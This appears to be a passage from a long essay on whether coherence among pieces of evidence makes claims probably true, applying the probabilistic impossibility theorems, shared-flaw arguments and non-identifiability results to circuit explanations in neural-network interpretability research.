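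Bovens and Hartmann prefer to give up the assumption that any two sets can be ranked. They compare their theorem to Kenneth Arrow's proof that no ranking of social welfare can meet four modest conditions. Their own conditions are that coherence applies to sets of claims, that it depends only on the claims' probabilities, that it ranks all sets, and that more coherence means more probability, other things being equal. They consider the third the weakest. Symptoms that all point to one disease are clearly more coherent than symptoms that rarely occur together, but when some symptoms in a set support one another and others conflict, there may be no answer to whether that set is more coherent than another. A partial ranking can place D above S and leave both unranked against S′, whereas if both were tied with S′, they would have to be tied with each other.

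Meijs and Douven respond to Olsson's theorem by accepting the uninformative measure. They doubt that people have clear intuitions about whether one case of complete agreement is more coherent than another. Olsson replies that witnesses often agree completely, and that the probability of what they say can vary greatly when they do. A measure that gives all these cases the same score doesn't help in judging them.

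### What else should be equal?

Another response, suggested by Meijs and Douven, is to compare only sets whose claims have the same individual probabilities. On this view, coherence is what makes the claims more or less probable together than their individual probabilities would suggest. This condition excludes the original example, because the three individual probabilities add up to 0.85 in S and 1.25 in S′. Meijs and Douven knew of no counterexample under this condition but did not prove that there were none.

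There are some. Suppose that every claim in two sets has a probability of ⅓:

| Set | a₀ | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | Posterior at x = 0.1 | At x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| T′ | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.19 |

T′ should be the more coherent set, since its claims are more likely to be true together, and it scores higher on both the Shogenji and Glass–Olsson measures. But T is more probable when the sources are reliable.

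Holding both the individual probabilities and a₀ fixed prevents reversals between sets of three claims. But the Shogenji measure depends only on those quantities, so it would give the same score to every set that meets the condition. Reversals also return with four claims. For example, sets with probabilities (0.05, 0.20, 0.50, 0.10, 0.15) and (0.05, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35, 0.05) can meet the condition, and their order reverses at x = 0.5.

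The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that adding conditions may eventually make coherence truth-conducive by definition. This happens to the Shogenji measure if one ignores the reports and, as Shogenji once proposed, holds fixed its denominator, the product of the propositions' individual probabilities. A higher score then just means a higher joint probability. Several other measures are not truth-conducive even under this condition. Meijs and Douven construct two sets with equal products for which Fitelson's measure and four others all give the higher score to the set with the lower joint probability, 0.0004 against 0.001.

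### Huemer's objections

Huemer rejects two assumptions behind the theorems. One is the standard condition of independence, which Huemer replaces with a weaker one. The weaker condition helped against the proof that worthless reports stay worthless, because a single exception was enough to refute it. It doesn't help in the same way here, because conditionally independent and partially reliable reports also satisfy it, and the reversals remain possible. To protect a claim about all cases, a coherentist needs a stricter condition that excludes more of them.

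Huemer also questions whether coherence depends only on the probabilities of the claims, an assumption he calls the Content Determination Thesis. Dropping it would block both proofs, because coherence could then depend on how reliable the sources are, and S′ could be more coherent than S with good sources but less coherent with poor ones. But two witnesses who tell the same story seem to agree equally well however reliable they are. Olsson adds that coherence was supposed to help people who don't know how reliable their sources are, and they couldn't calculate a measure that required knowing this.

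### What survives

The theorems show that a more coherent set of claims is not always more probable, but it may still be more probable in most cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Staffan Angere's computer simulations found that, for almost all the established measures, the more coherent set is usually also the more probable one. In *Coherence as a heuristic* (2008), Angere compared the measures as rules of thumb for people with partial knowledge. When people had very little knowledge, the measures were about equally good, but the prior probability of the claims was about as good too, which suggests that coherence adds little to it in those conditions. The measures differed more as knowledge increased.

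Hartmann and Trpin held the prior fixed in their simulations and tested whether coherence could distinguish entirely true sets of claims from sets containing a falsehood. They generated random sets of two to seven claims and measured the chance that a true set would be rated more coherent than a false one. A chance of 0.5 would be no better than guessing, and 1 would be perfect. Averaged over all set sizes and priors, the results for the four coherence measures they tested ranged from about 0.56 to 0.72, a modest advantage over guessing. An important condition was that every claim in the simulations had a true piece of evidence that made it more probable.

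Coherence might instead be a sign that the sources are reliable. *Reliability conducive measures of coherence* (Olsson and Schubert, 2007) explored this possibility. In some restricted situations, a higher score on the Shogenji measure does make it more probable that the sources are reliable. With Olsson's witnesses, if r = 0.1, agreement on "Smith" raises the probability that a given witness is a truth-teller to 0.17, and agreement on "Smith, Jones or Brown" raises it to 0.12. If r = 0.5, the probabilities are 0.85 and 0.68. The more specific agreement is better evidence of reliability in both cases, even though the more specific claim is less probable when r = 0.1. However, *Is coherence conducive to reliability?* (Schubert, 2012) proved that no coherence measure tracks reliability in this way in general.

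A weaker result concerns single beliefs. Roche, in *On the truth-conduciveness of coherence*, argues that learning that a person's beliefs are coherent makes any given one of them more likely to be true. If one belief is true, it is more likely that they all are. Beliefs that are all true must be consistent, and consistent beliefs are more likely to be coherent. Under conditions that Roche finds plausible, it follows that the truth of one belief makes coherence more probable, and therefore that coherence makes the belief more probable. In one of Roche's examples, learning that the beliefs are coherent raises the probability of the belief from 0.28 to 0.5, but learning only that they are consistent raises it by the same amount. Roche concedes that the same argument works for the property of being consistent and prime in number, and that coherentists should not take much comfort from it.

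Lewis wanted high coherence to make truth highly probable however slight the witnesses' reliability, and none of these results shows that it does. Some later work therefore examines how strongly reports support a hypothesis instead of how well they fit together. In *Why does coherence appear truth-conducive?*, Shogenji considers a model in which a hypothesis's probability is determined by its prior probability and its relation to each separate piece of evidence. Once those are known, coherence among the pieces doesn't change that probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lydia McGrew proposes to call evidence coherent relative to a hypothesis if together it makes the hypothesis more probable and every piece contributes to that effect. Coherence of this kind does support the hypothesis, but judging it requires knowing how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis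 were false.

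## Do these results apply to explanations of neural networks?

Lewis, Olsson, and Bovens and Hartmann wrote about witnesses and medical tests, so their results apply to neural networks only by analogy. Agreement between pieces of evidence supports a claim only when that agreement would be less likely if the claim were false. For a claim about a neural network, this means asking how often attention patterns, ablations and other tests would all support a wrong description.

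In the analogy, each method is a witness, and its results are reports of claims about components. Besides ablations and attention patterns, common methods include probes and feature labels. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property of the input, such as whether a name is a repeat, from a network's activations. To produce feature labels, researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents activations as combinations of a few "features", and label each feature with the concept it seems to stand for.

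The IOI explanation resembles both situations in the theorems. Ablations, attention patterns and parameters all support one claim about the Name Mover Heads, much as Olsson's two witnesses make the same claim. Separate experiments support different claims about the seven groups of heads, much as Bovens and Hartmann's sources support different claims.

For explanations of neural networks, the theorems serve only as a warning. They do not show that a coherent circuit explanation is improbable, or that reversals are common among such explanations. They also concern measures calculated from probabilities, which interpretability researchers do not normally assign to their claims before judging an explanation coherent. The simpler results about witnesses apply more directly. Agreement between methods may be weak evidence if the methods are not credible individually, or if something other than the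 truth links their results.

### Is each method credible by itself?

A method is credible about a claim if its likelihood ratio for that claim is above 1, so the same method can be credible about one claim and provide almost no evidence for another. A successful probe is good evidence that activations contain some information, but *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) points out that it is much weaker evidence that the network uses that information. The paper adds that a probe does not show where the information came from. For example, a probe might find that an image classifier represents whiskers in a picture of a cat when the classifier has mistaken blades of grass for whiskers.

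Transformers make the first problem worse, because information in the residual stream stays there unless a later component removes it. A probe can therefore find information at points where no component uses it. Suppose a probe always succeeds when the network uses some information, and succeeds 80% of the time when it does not. The likelihood ratio is 1.25, so a positive result raises the probability that the network uses the information from 0.1 to only 0.12.

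An attention pattern shows where a head reads from, but not what it writes or whether the output depends on it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) warns that probes and attention patterns can mislead when researchers apply them to raw activations, because networks spread features over many neurons and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

*Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, lists assumptions behind the common methods. Researchers who replace a component's activation with one from another run assume that their target components account for all the causal paths, that the replacement does not open a normally dormant path, and that their measure of the output captures the behaviour they care about. Researchers who label features assume that the autoencoder has found the network's own features, not an arbitrary re-description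 of them, and that each feature stands for a single concept. If one of these assumptions fails, a positive result may be almost as likely when the claim is false as when it is true.

Most of these methods plausibly have some credibility for the claims they suit. How much is harder to say, because researchers seldom know the right answer in advance and so can't count a method's mistakes. Jacovi and colleagues describe tests that address this by planting a known answer. Researchers add a watermark to the training data, always paired with the same label, and then check whether an explanation method points to it. They caution that such a test provides evidence only for inputs that contain the watermark.

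### Are the methods independent?

Ablations, attention patterns and calculations from parameters are different kinds of evidence, but that does not make them independent. In *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, Stegenga and Menon (2017) argue that methods can differ in their materials and theories without being conditionally independent. The guarantee that a further positive result adds support comes from conditional independence.

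Mesosomes illustrate the danger of relying on different methods that share a doubtful step. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists saw these structures in bacteria with both electron and light microscopes, and after preserving the cells in several ways. Most biologists now believe that preparing the samples created the structures. All the evidence had depended on that preparation.

A claim that depends on a bottleneck can still be true. In 1944 Avery, MacLeod and McCarty used six kinds of test to argue that DNA is the substance that transforms one type of bacterium into another. Critics replied that the substance they tested might still contain a little protein, since the chemical tests of the time could miss up to 5%. The agreement of the six tests could not answer the critics, because the substance had been purified in the same way for all of them, but biologists now accept the claim. Some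 shared assumptions are too well established to be bottlenecks. For example, every experiment on a network assumes that the computer did its arithmetic correctly, but this hardly weakens the evidence.

In circuit research, different kinds of evidence can share an error because they come from similar prompts. Wang and colleagues measured both attention and the effects of ablation on sentences built from the same templates, and they took replacement activations from similar sentences with other names. The calculation from parameters is less affected by the choice of prompts, since it depends mainly on a head's own weights. For example, the evidence from IOI sentences consistently indicated that head 10.7 lowers the logits of names, but more tests on those sentences would not have revealed that it also lowers the logits of other tokens.

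*Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) describes a similar failure. Three tests supported the proposed role of the attention heads it examined. The heads were necessary for the behaviour, a probe could read the relevant information from them, and restoring their activations on the same prompt repaired the behaviour. But their computation did not transfer cleanly from one prompt to another. The paper's test on Llama was invalid, so the result may not extend to other models.

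The researcher is another common factor. Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the Name Movers, so their claims about the seven groups are not independent. A mistake about the Name Movers could have influenced which earlier heads they looked for and how they interpreted those heads, and the resulting account would still have been coherent. Similarly, two sources in the murder case saw only the butler's jacket and inferred the rest.

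Results can be connected even without a bottleneck. In an example of Stegenga and Menon's, half the suspects in a murder come from La Jolla, and the murderer left a blond hair and some type A blood. Of the La Jolla suspects, 60% are blond and 60% have type A blood. Both figures are 40% for the other suspects, so each clue alone raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both characteristics, compared with 40% of the others, so together the clues lower that probability from a half to a third. Stegenga and Menon admit that the case is contrived and do not suggest that such cases are common, but they think experimenters will often be unable to tell whether their evidence is conditionally independent.

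### How much can a shared flaw matter?

Suppose a claim about a head has a prior probability of 0.1, and each method gives a positive result with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. Each positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 3, so three conditionally independent positive results turn odds of 1 to 9 into odds of 27 to 9, which is a probability of 0.75.

Now add a 10% chance that the prompts or the replacement activations have a flaw that makes every method give a positive result, whether or not the claim is true. The probability that n methods all give positive results becomes

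- 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9ⁿ if the claim is true
- 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3ⁿ if the claim is false.

For three methods these come to 0.756 and 0.124, and the claim's probability is only 0.40.

| Number of methods, all positive | Probability of the claim with no possible flaw | Probability of the claim with a 10% chance of a flaw | Probability that the flaw is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
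| 4 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| 10 | over 0.999 | 0.31 | 0.76 |

After the fourth method, further agreement lowers the probability of the claim. Even if the claim is true and there is no flaw, ten methods that are each right 90% of the time will all give positive results only about 35% of the time. A long unbroken run is therefore better explained by the flaw, which produces positive results whether or not the claim is true. As the number of methods grows, the probability of the claim falls back towards 0.1. A negative result can leave the claim more probable than another positive result would. The claim has a probability of 0.56 if four out of five methods give positive results, because the flaw can't then be present, but only 0.41 if all five do.

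The numbers for the head are invented, but the pattern comes from *Too good to be true*, in which Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) applied it to police line-ups. They used experimental estimates that witnesses pick out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time, and assumed that guilt and innocence were equally probable beforehand. If there is a 1% chance that the line-up is biased and leads each witness to pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%. They see the same reasoning in an ancient Jewish rule that a defendant should go free if all the judges condemned him.

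The result depends on what the flaw does. Gunn and colleagues note that if the tests are still slightly informative when the flaw is present, enough agreement will bring the probability back up towards 1. Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, likewise find that the value of consistent results changes with how one models an unreliable source. The chance of a flaw also matters. If it is 1%, the probability of the claim about the head peaks at 0.85, after six methods.

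In the 10% case, though, researchers with three positive results would gain more by investigating the flaw than by adding methods. More agreement of the same kind cannot raise the probability above 0.42, but ruling out the flaw, perhaps by using new prompts and a different kind of replacement, would raise it from 0.40 to 0.75.

### Coherence in place of proof

Researchers rely on agreement partly because they cannot check an explanation directly. Jacovi and colleagues argue that people generally treat explanations this way, accepting them if they are coherent because proving them correct is usually intractable. They call an explanation coherent if further observations do not contradict the understanding it gives people. Someone who watches a ball disappear under a cup and believes it is still there has a coherent understanding if the ball is there when the cup comes off.

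Coherence in this sense means how well a theory fits new observations, which makes it closer to an ordinary test of predictions. The impossibility theorems are about how well claims already made fit together, so they do not count directly against this kind of coherence.

With some reservations, Jacovi and colleagues describe common measures of faithfulness as relaxed tests for coherence in this sense. Some test whether a method gives similar explanations for similar inputs, and others test whether people can predict the model's output from an explanation. Another, called fidelity, measures how well a simpler model mimics the original. A circuit's faithfulness score fits this description, with the circuit as the simpler model.

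Any such test covers a limited range of inputs, and Jacovi and colleagues describe coherence as relative to a budget for finding contradictions. The three-step IOI algorithm, for instance, was contradicted only on sentences that repeat both names. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is useful for a successful explanation but not necessary. That conclusion is plausible if success means giving people an understanding that holds up in use, but it does not help someone who needs to know whether the network will behave as expected on untested inputs.

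### Do coherent mechanisms have to be true?

In *Models, Mechanisms, and Coherence*, Colombo, Hartmann and van Iersel argue that a good mechanistic explanation need not be true. Their subject is biology, and their main example is the action potential, the electrical pulse with which neurons communicate. On their view, scientists can define the parts and activities of a mechanism, keep the definitions that fit the evidence and accepted knowledge, and use the model for prediction and control without believing everything in it. Hodgkin and Huxley's model of the action potential included an "activation particle" that did not correspond to any real feature of the mechanism, but the model was legitimate and neuroscientists still use its framework. Citing the impossibility theorems, Colombo and colleagues hold that coherence can guide the choice between models without making the chosen model probably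 true.

Someone who took this view of the IOI circuit could keep the label "Name Mover Head" for as long as it helped predict the effects of ablations. That may be enough for some practical purposes, but it doesn't address whether the explanation is faithful. There is also less reason to be agnostic about networks than about cells, because attention heads exist by design and researchers can read every number in them. The doubt is about the roles researchers assign to the heads and about entities they construct, such as sparse autoencoder features.

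Thagard (2006), in *Coherence, Truth, and the Development of Scientific Knowledge*, argues the opposite, that the right kind of coherence does lead to truth. Thagard concedes that many coherent theories were false. The phlogiston theory held that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. It also explained rusting and breathing, and it dominated chemistry for most of the eighteenth century. So explaining more kinds of facts, which Thagard calls broadening, is not enough. A theory must also deepen, meaning that scientists find an underlying mechanism, supported by independent evidence, that explains why the theory works. The germ theory of disease deepened when biologists discovered how viruses enter cells and reproduce. Nobody found such a mechanism for phlogiston. Thagard concludes that the most coherent available theory is at least approximately true if it has both broadened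 and deepened.

Colombo and colleagues object that Thagard overlooks the impossibility theorems. This is only partly fair, because Thagard rejects the probabilistic approach that the theorems belong to. Thagard argues that scientific theories do not have frequencies, that degrees of belief may be far from the truth, and that nobody has the many conditional probabilities the calculations require. But these arguments do not establish a link between explanatory coherence and truth. Thagard supports that link with examples from the history of science, and allows that counterexamples may turn up. Newton's theory of gravity is already a difficult case, because general relativity arguably deepened it but also showed it to be wrong in places. This is one reason Thagard claims only approximate truth.

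Thagard's standard separates better-supported parts of the IOI explanation from weaker ones. The account of head 10.7 as suppressing repeated tokens has broadened from IOI sentences to ordinary web text, but the three-step algorithm has not. Deepening would mean showing how a head's weights produce its role, which Wang and colleagues began to do when they calculated what the Name Movers write. However, deepening may be a weaker sign of truth here than in biology. Thagard argues that it works because the world is organised into parts made of smaller parts, and training does not guarantee that a network is organised this way.

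### Interventions and contradictions

Unlike a court, interpretability researchers can rerun the event they are studying. They can give a network any input, replace any activation and repeat the experiment as often as they like. Repetition alone removes only chance errors, because a second run with the same prompts repeats any flaw in them. But researchers can also vary the prompts, the kind of ablation and the analyst, which lets them test for a shared flaw instead of guessing how likely one is.

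Colombo and colleagues doubt that intervention avoids the problem of coherence, because scientists often judge whether an intervention worked by whether its result fits plausible theories and the results of other instruments. This objection is weaker for networks than for neurons, because a change in a logit can be measured exactly. But researchers still have to interpret the change. For example, the "backup" role was an interpretation of the performance that survived the Name Movers' ablation. Ahmad and colleagues could challenge that interpretation because they could experiment on the same model again.

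Incoherence is also more informative than coherence. If two claims contradict each other, at least one is false, however reliable the methods behind them, whereas claims that agree may all be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that signs of incoherence are often a good reason to consider revising one's beliefs, and the impossibility theorems do not affect this. For example, a mismatch between label and experiments raised doubts about Pythia's head 2.6.

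Claims that fit together badly without contradicting each other are weaker evidence of error than a contradiction is, because they can all be true, as the first two claims about Tweety were. A flaw that pushes every method towards the same answer produces no incoherence, so checking for incoherence won't reveal it.

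## Can incompatible explanations of one network pass the same tests?

Passing an intervention test is strong evidence for an explanation only if rival explanations would have failed it. Coherentists face a similar problem, called the alternative-systems objection, because contradictory systems of belief can be equally coherent. Interpretability papers often refer to "the circuit" for a task, as if the tests had ruled out every other candidate.

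Méloux and colleagues checked this assumption on networks small enough to search exhaustively. They borrowed the term "identifiable" from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data determine its parameters uniquely. They call an explanation identifiable if no other explanation satisfies the chosen tests. Two explanations can differ without being incompatible, since one may be more detailed than the other. They therefore fixed the behaviour to be explained and the kind of explanation allowed, and counted two explanations as incompatible if they proposed different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

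### Circuit error, consistency and interchange interventions

Researchers who look for a circuit first need to know whether it behaves like the whole network. Circuit error measures how often it does not:

circuit error = 1 − (number of inputs on which circuit and network agree) / (number of inputs tested).

A perfect circuit has zero error. Researchers interpret it by looking for a consistent mapping, meaning one under which the translated activations follow the algorithm's steps.

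Researchers who start with an algorithm use interchange interventions instead. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that it adds the first two and then adds the third to their sum. On the inputs 1, 3 and 5, the intermediate sum is 4 and the output is 9. On 4, 5 and 6, the intermediate sum is 9. Replacing the 4 with this 9 in the first calculation changes the algorithm's output to 9 + 5 = 14. To test whether a neuron holds the intermediate sum, researchers copy its activation from the network's run on 4, 5 and 6 into its run on 1, 3 and 5. An output of 14 is evidence for the hypothesis.

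Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the fraction of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If the outputs match after every swap, for every variable, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under the chosen mapping, meaning that changing part of the network has the same effect as changing the corresponding variable in the algorithm. Swapping is a stricter test than comparing outputs without swaps, because a network can add perfectly without computing the intermediate sum.

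### Two readings of one circuit

Méloux and colleagues trained small networks to compute XOR, a function that equals 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The networks had two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers looked for explanations made of logic gates, so every neuron had to stand for 0 or 1, with a cut-off separating low activations from high ones.

In one network, they list 24 consistent readings of a single perfect circuit. Two of these readings disagree about which of two neurons in the first hidden layer, P and Q, is a NAND gate and which is a NOR gate. Each neuron's activation is highest when both inputs are 0, lower when one input is 1, and lowest when both are 1. With a cut-off of −0.003, P is on unless both inputs are 1, which makes it a NAND gate. With a cut-off of 0.321, P is on only when both inputs are 0, which makes it a NOR gate. Q can also be either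 gate, depending on its cut-off. A neuron in the next layer, R, is off only when the NAND gate is on and the NOR gate is off, and the output reverses R.

| Inputs | First reading: P is NAND, Q is NOR | Second reading: P is NOR, Q is NAND | R in both readings | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | P = 1, Q = 1 | P = 1, Q = 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One 0 and one 1 | P = 1, Q = 0 | P = 0, Q = 1 | 0 | 1 |
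| 1 and 1 | P = 0, Q = 0 | P = 0, Q = 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both readings fit every activation and give the right output, but they assign P and Q opposite roles. P and Q may instead track how many inputs are 1, in which case both readings are simplifications. The search could not find that explanation because it allowed each neuron only two values, so some of the ambiguity comes from the kind of explanation the researchers permitted.

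An interchange intervention could distinguish the two readings. Suppose both inputs are 1, and we replace P's activation with its activation from a run where one input was 0 and the other was 1. On the first reading, P changes from 0 to 1 and the output should become 1, while on the second, P and the output both stay at 0. Consistency can't distinguish the readings because it covers only activations that occur in normal runs.

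Méloux and colleagues did use interchange interventions when they searched the same network algorithm-first. Of 56 logical formulas for XOR, four passed, with 12 mappings between them. In all 12, Q detects whether both inputs are 1, which supports the second reading. But the mappings differ on the other step, which some place in P and others in a third neuron that the circuit leaves out. The four formulas are also similar, since two differ only in how they use negation and the other two add a redundant step. So the stricter test removed only some of the ambiguity in this network.

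### How many explanations passed

The study's main example is another XOR network of the same size. The circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, or 45,543 in total. The algorithm-first search tried only two candidate algorithms, and both fitted perfectly. Together they had 159 perfect mappings, not counting redundant variants. These mappings are arguably more troubling than the 45,543 readings, because only the mappings had to pass intervention tests.

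Méloux and colleagues then repeated the searches with other logic gates, random starting points and network sizes. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. These medians exclude networks where the search found none. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. The circuit-first totals are underestimates because the researchers skipped circuits that used most of the network.

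More demanding training reduced the ambiguity a little. When a network of fixed size had to learn several gates at once, the number of explanations fell, presumably because the network had less spare capacity, but the fall was statistically significant only up to four gates. Training to a much lower error modestly reduced the number of algorithms that fitted. Adding noise to the inputs cut the number of perfect circuits from an average of 52.3 to 28.6, but raised the total number of readings from 107,000 to 285,000.

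### Do larger networks have the same problem?

An exhaustive search is impossible in a large network, so Méloux and colleagues searched part of one. They trained a network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s in the MNIST dataset. It had 784 inputs and two layers of 128 neurons, followed by layers of only three neurons each. They cut the network in two and searched the narrow end, using the activations that real images produced there, and found 3,209 valid circuits. If the wide part contains even one valid circuit, that circuit can be joined to any of the 3,209, so the whole network has at least that many. They did not count readings of these circuits or use interchange interventions.

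These results don't show how common the problem is in language models, which are far larger and learn far more tasks. In the small networks, increasing size raised the number of explanations, while adding tasks reduced it. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) provides some evidence from real language models. Yavuz studied two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then from Simba to the villain, Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step alone. This usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer, "Simba", to the correct one. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. Among the questions where replacing all 12 changed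 the preferred answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each do so alone for 3 of 10 questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B. This was more common when the model's confidence in its answer was low, although Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results.

Two such subsets may both contribute to the normal answer, so they are rival explanations only if someone presents one of them as the mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls it overdetermination when several causes are each enough to produce an effect, and treats this as the main reason causal tests fail to pick out one explanation.

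*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect a large model to contain many different circuits that produce the same answer. If the contributions of the model's connections are approximately additive, and there are a huge number of possible subsets of connections, then some very different subsets will have almost the same total contribution. When the model prefers its answer by a clear margin, a small difference in the total won't change that answer. The proof shows that such circuits exist, but not that the usual search methods would find them.

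*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) ran circuit searches on GPT-2 small for the IOI task, using thousands of combinations of published settings. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections. This is weaker evidence of non-identifiability than it looks, because changing the settings also changed the test that each circuit had to pass. The circuits also ranged from 10 connections to 10,000, and a very small circuit can contain only a small fraction of a very large one's connections.

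### Can any algorithm be mapped onto any network?

Méloux and colleagues assigned algorithm steps to neurons, but language models often spread information across many neurons. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, a reversible function that converts a layer's activations into an equally long list of new numbers. They assign some of these numbers to the algorithm's variables, swap them between runs, convert the result back into activations and let the network continue. Distributed alignment search, the standard method, adjusts the map until the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's. The map is normally linear, in effect a rotation. This reflects the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks store each feature along certain directions in the space of activations.

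Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires a linear map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without this restriction, any algorithm that solves a task can be mapped perfectly onto any network that solves it. The proof has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all texts can.
- Different inputs never produce identical activations in any layer.
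- Every possible output can be obtained from every layer by choosing suitable activations.
- The network is deep and wide enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order, with some room to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer on every input.

The proof relies on the map being able to compute the algorithm's variables itself. No two inputs produce the same activations, so a sufficiently complicated map can use the activations to identify the input and look up the value the algorithm's variable would have for it, even if the network never computes that value. Swaps then create combinations of numbers that no ordinary input produces. The map can convert each of these into unused activations that make the network give the output the algorithm predicts. IIA is then perfect for every algorithm, so a perfect score is not evidence that the network implements any particular one.

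The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second almost certainly holds for transformers before training, if one ignores rounding. They concede that the third can fail in theory, but cite evidence that language models can produce nearly any token in practice. More importantly, they prove only that a suitable map exists. It might not be learnable from a reasonable number of examples, and a map that memorised its examples might fail on new ones.

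Sutter and colleagues showed experimentally that such maps can often be learned. They tested a simple algorithm for the IOI task on Pythia models of four sizes. The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA, and it outputs B for ABAB and A for ABBA. With a non-linear map, IIA reached 100% at every model size even when the parameters were still random and the model could not do the task at all. With a linear map, IIA came close to 100% only in the fully trained model, and rose during training roughly as the model's own performance did.

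When the test sentences used names that had not appeared in the map's training, even a complicated map failed on the random version of the largest model, though it still worked perfectly on the trained version. This suggests testing maps on new names, because a map that has memorised particular names should fail on others.

Another experiment shows that this check is not always enough. Sutter and colleagues trained small networks to compute "(p and q) or (q and r)" with a known algorithm, where p, q and r each say whether two parts of the input are equal. One algorithm evaluates "p and q" and "q and r" separately, then checks whether at least one is true. The other evaluates q and "p or r", then checks whether both are true. When they trained a network to use the first algorithm in its second layer, a linear map gave that algorithm an IIA of about 1 and the other about 0.75. With a non-linear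 map, the difference almost vanished. The same happened when they trained a network on the second algorithm. They measured IIA on fresh inputs, so the map for the wrong algorithm had not simply memorised examples.

Non-linear maps sometimes failed. On a related task, an algorithm whose only variable was a copy of the first part of the input stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect the maps they used were too small.

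### Would stricter rules leave one explanation?

Allowing only linear maps may rule out correct explanations and still admit wrong ones. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers some support for the restriction, since it reports no known case of a pretrained language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly. But researchers who use only linear maps would be unlikely to find such a case, and the paper cites clearer exceptions in smaller recurrent networks, which store sequences in layered, "onion"-like representations. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports linear maps that imitated a hypothesised variable by linking causally unrelated features. In the XOR network with 12 mappings, each step belonged to a single neuron, so complicated maps did not cause the disagreement.

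Choosing the sparsest circuit, the one with the fewest parts, did not single out one explanation in Méloux and colleagues' experiments, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a model with two equally small explanations that are mirror images of each other, so no general preference for simplicity could choose between them. Sparsity also can't help choose between interpretations of the same circuit, and one circuit can have many, as the example of P and Q showed.

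Méloux and colleagues are more hopeful about a stricter use of causal abstraction. The full theory requires an explanation to account for every state of the network, and they add that researchers should give causal evidence for leaving a component out. IIA as researchers use it does not require this. In the XOR example, researchers would have to explain what the third neuron does, and why the circuit could omit it when some mappings give it an essential step. But Sutter and colleagues' theorem implies that a stricter definition will achieve little if the map can still be arbitrarily complicated, so the definition also needs a justified limit on the map. They know of no principled way to set one and recommend deciding case by case.

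More varied interventions seem the most promising remedy, since a single swap is enough to separate the two readings of P and Q. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that adding tests can only shrink the set of explanations that fit perfectly. It also recommends repeating an analysis on a network with random parameters, to see whether the method finds an explanation where there is none. That check would have exposed the non-linear maps in the IOI experiment, but not the maps that fitted the wrong algorithm to a network trained on a known algorithm.

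### Does there need to be only one?

Some philosophers of science, called explanatory pluralists, hold that a complex system can have several good explanations. This is often uncontroversial. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that an interpretation depends on the level of detail a researcher chooses, so there is always more than one. At the most detailed level, a circuit is an interpretation of itself, though not a helpful one. But this kind of pluralism doesn't account for the XOR results, because Méloux and colleagues held the goal and the type of explanation fixed.

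They also consider a bolder comparison with physics. Lagrangian mechanics describes a system by its positions and velocities, and Hamiltonian mechanics by its positions and momenta. The two make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient. Philosophers call this underdetermination, because the evidence does not determine which theory is true. If explanations of networks are like this, asking which one is correct may be a mistake.

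The comparison holds only for explanations that agree about every possible experiment. For ordinary mechanical systems, physicists can translate one formulation into the other, so no measurement could favour either. But the two readings of P and Q predict different outputs after a swap, and they looked equivalent only because the consistency test did not include that swap. Since researchers can intervene on any part of a network, they should respond to two explanations that pass the same tests by looking for an experiment that distinguishes them, and accept both only if none can.

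A pragmatist would ask only that an explanation help people predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues think this position is reasonable if researchers state it openly. It makes uniqueness less important, but explanations that match on every test so far may still give different predictions for new inputs or interventions. For example, someone who relied on the wrong interpretation of P would predict the wrong output the first time they changed it.

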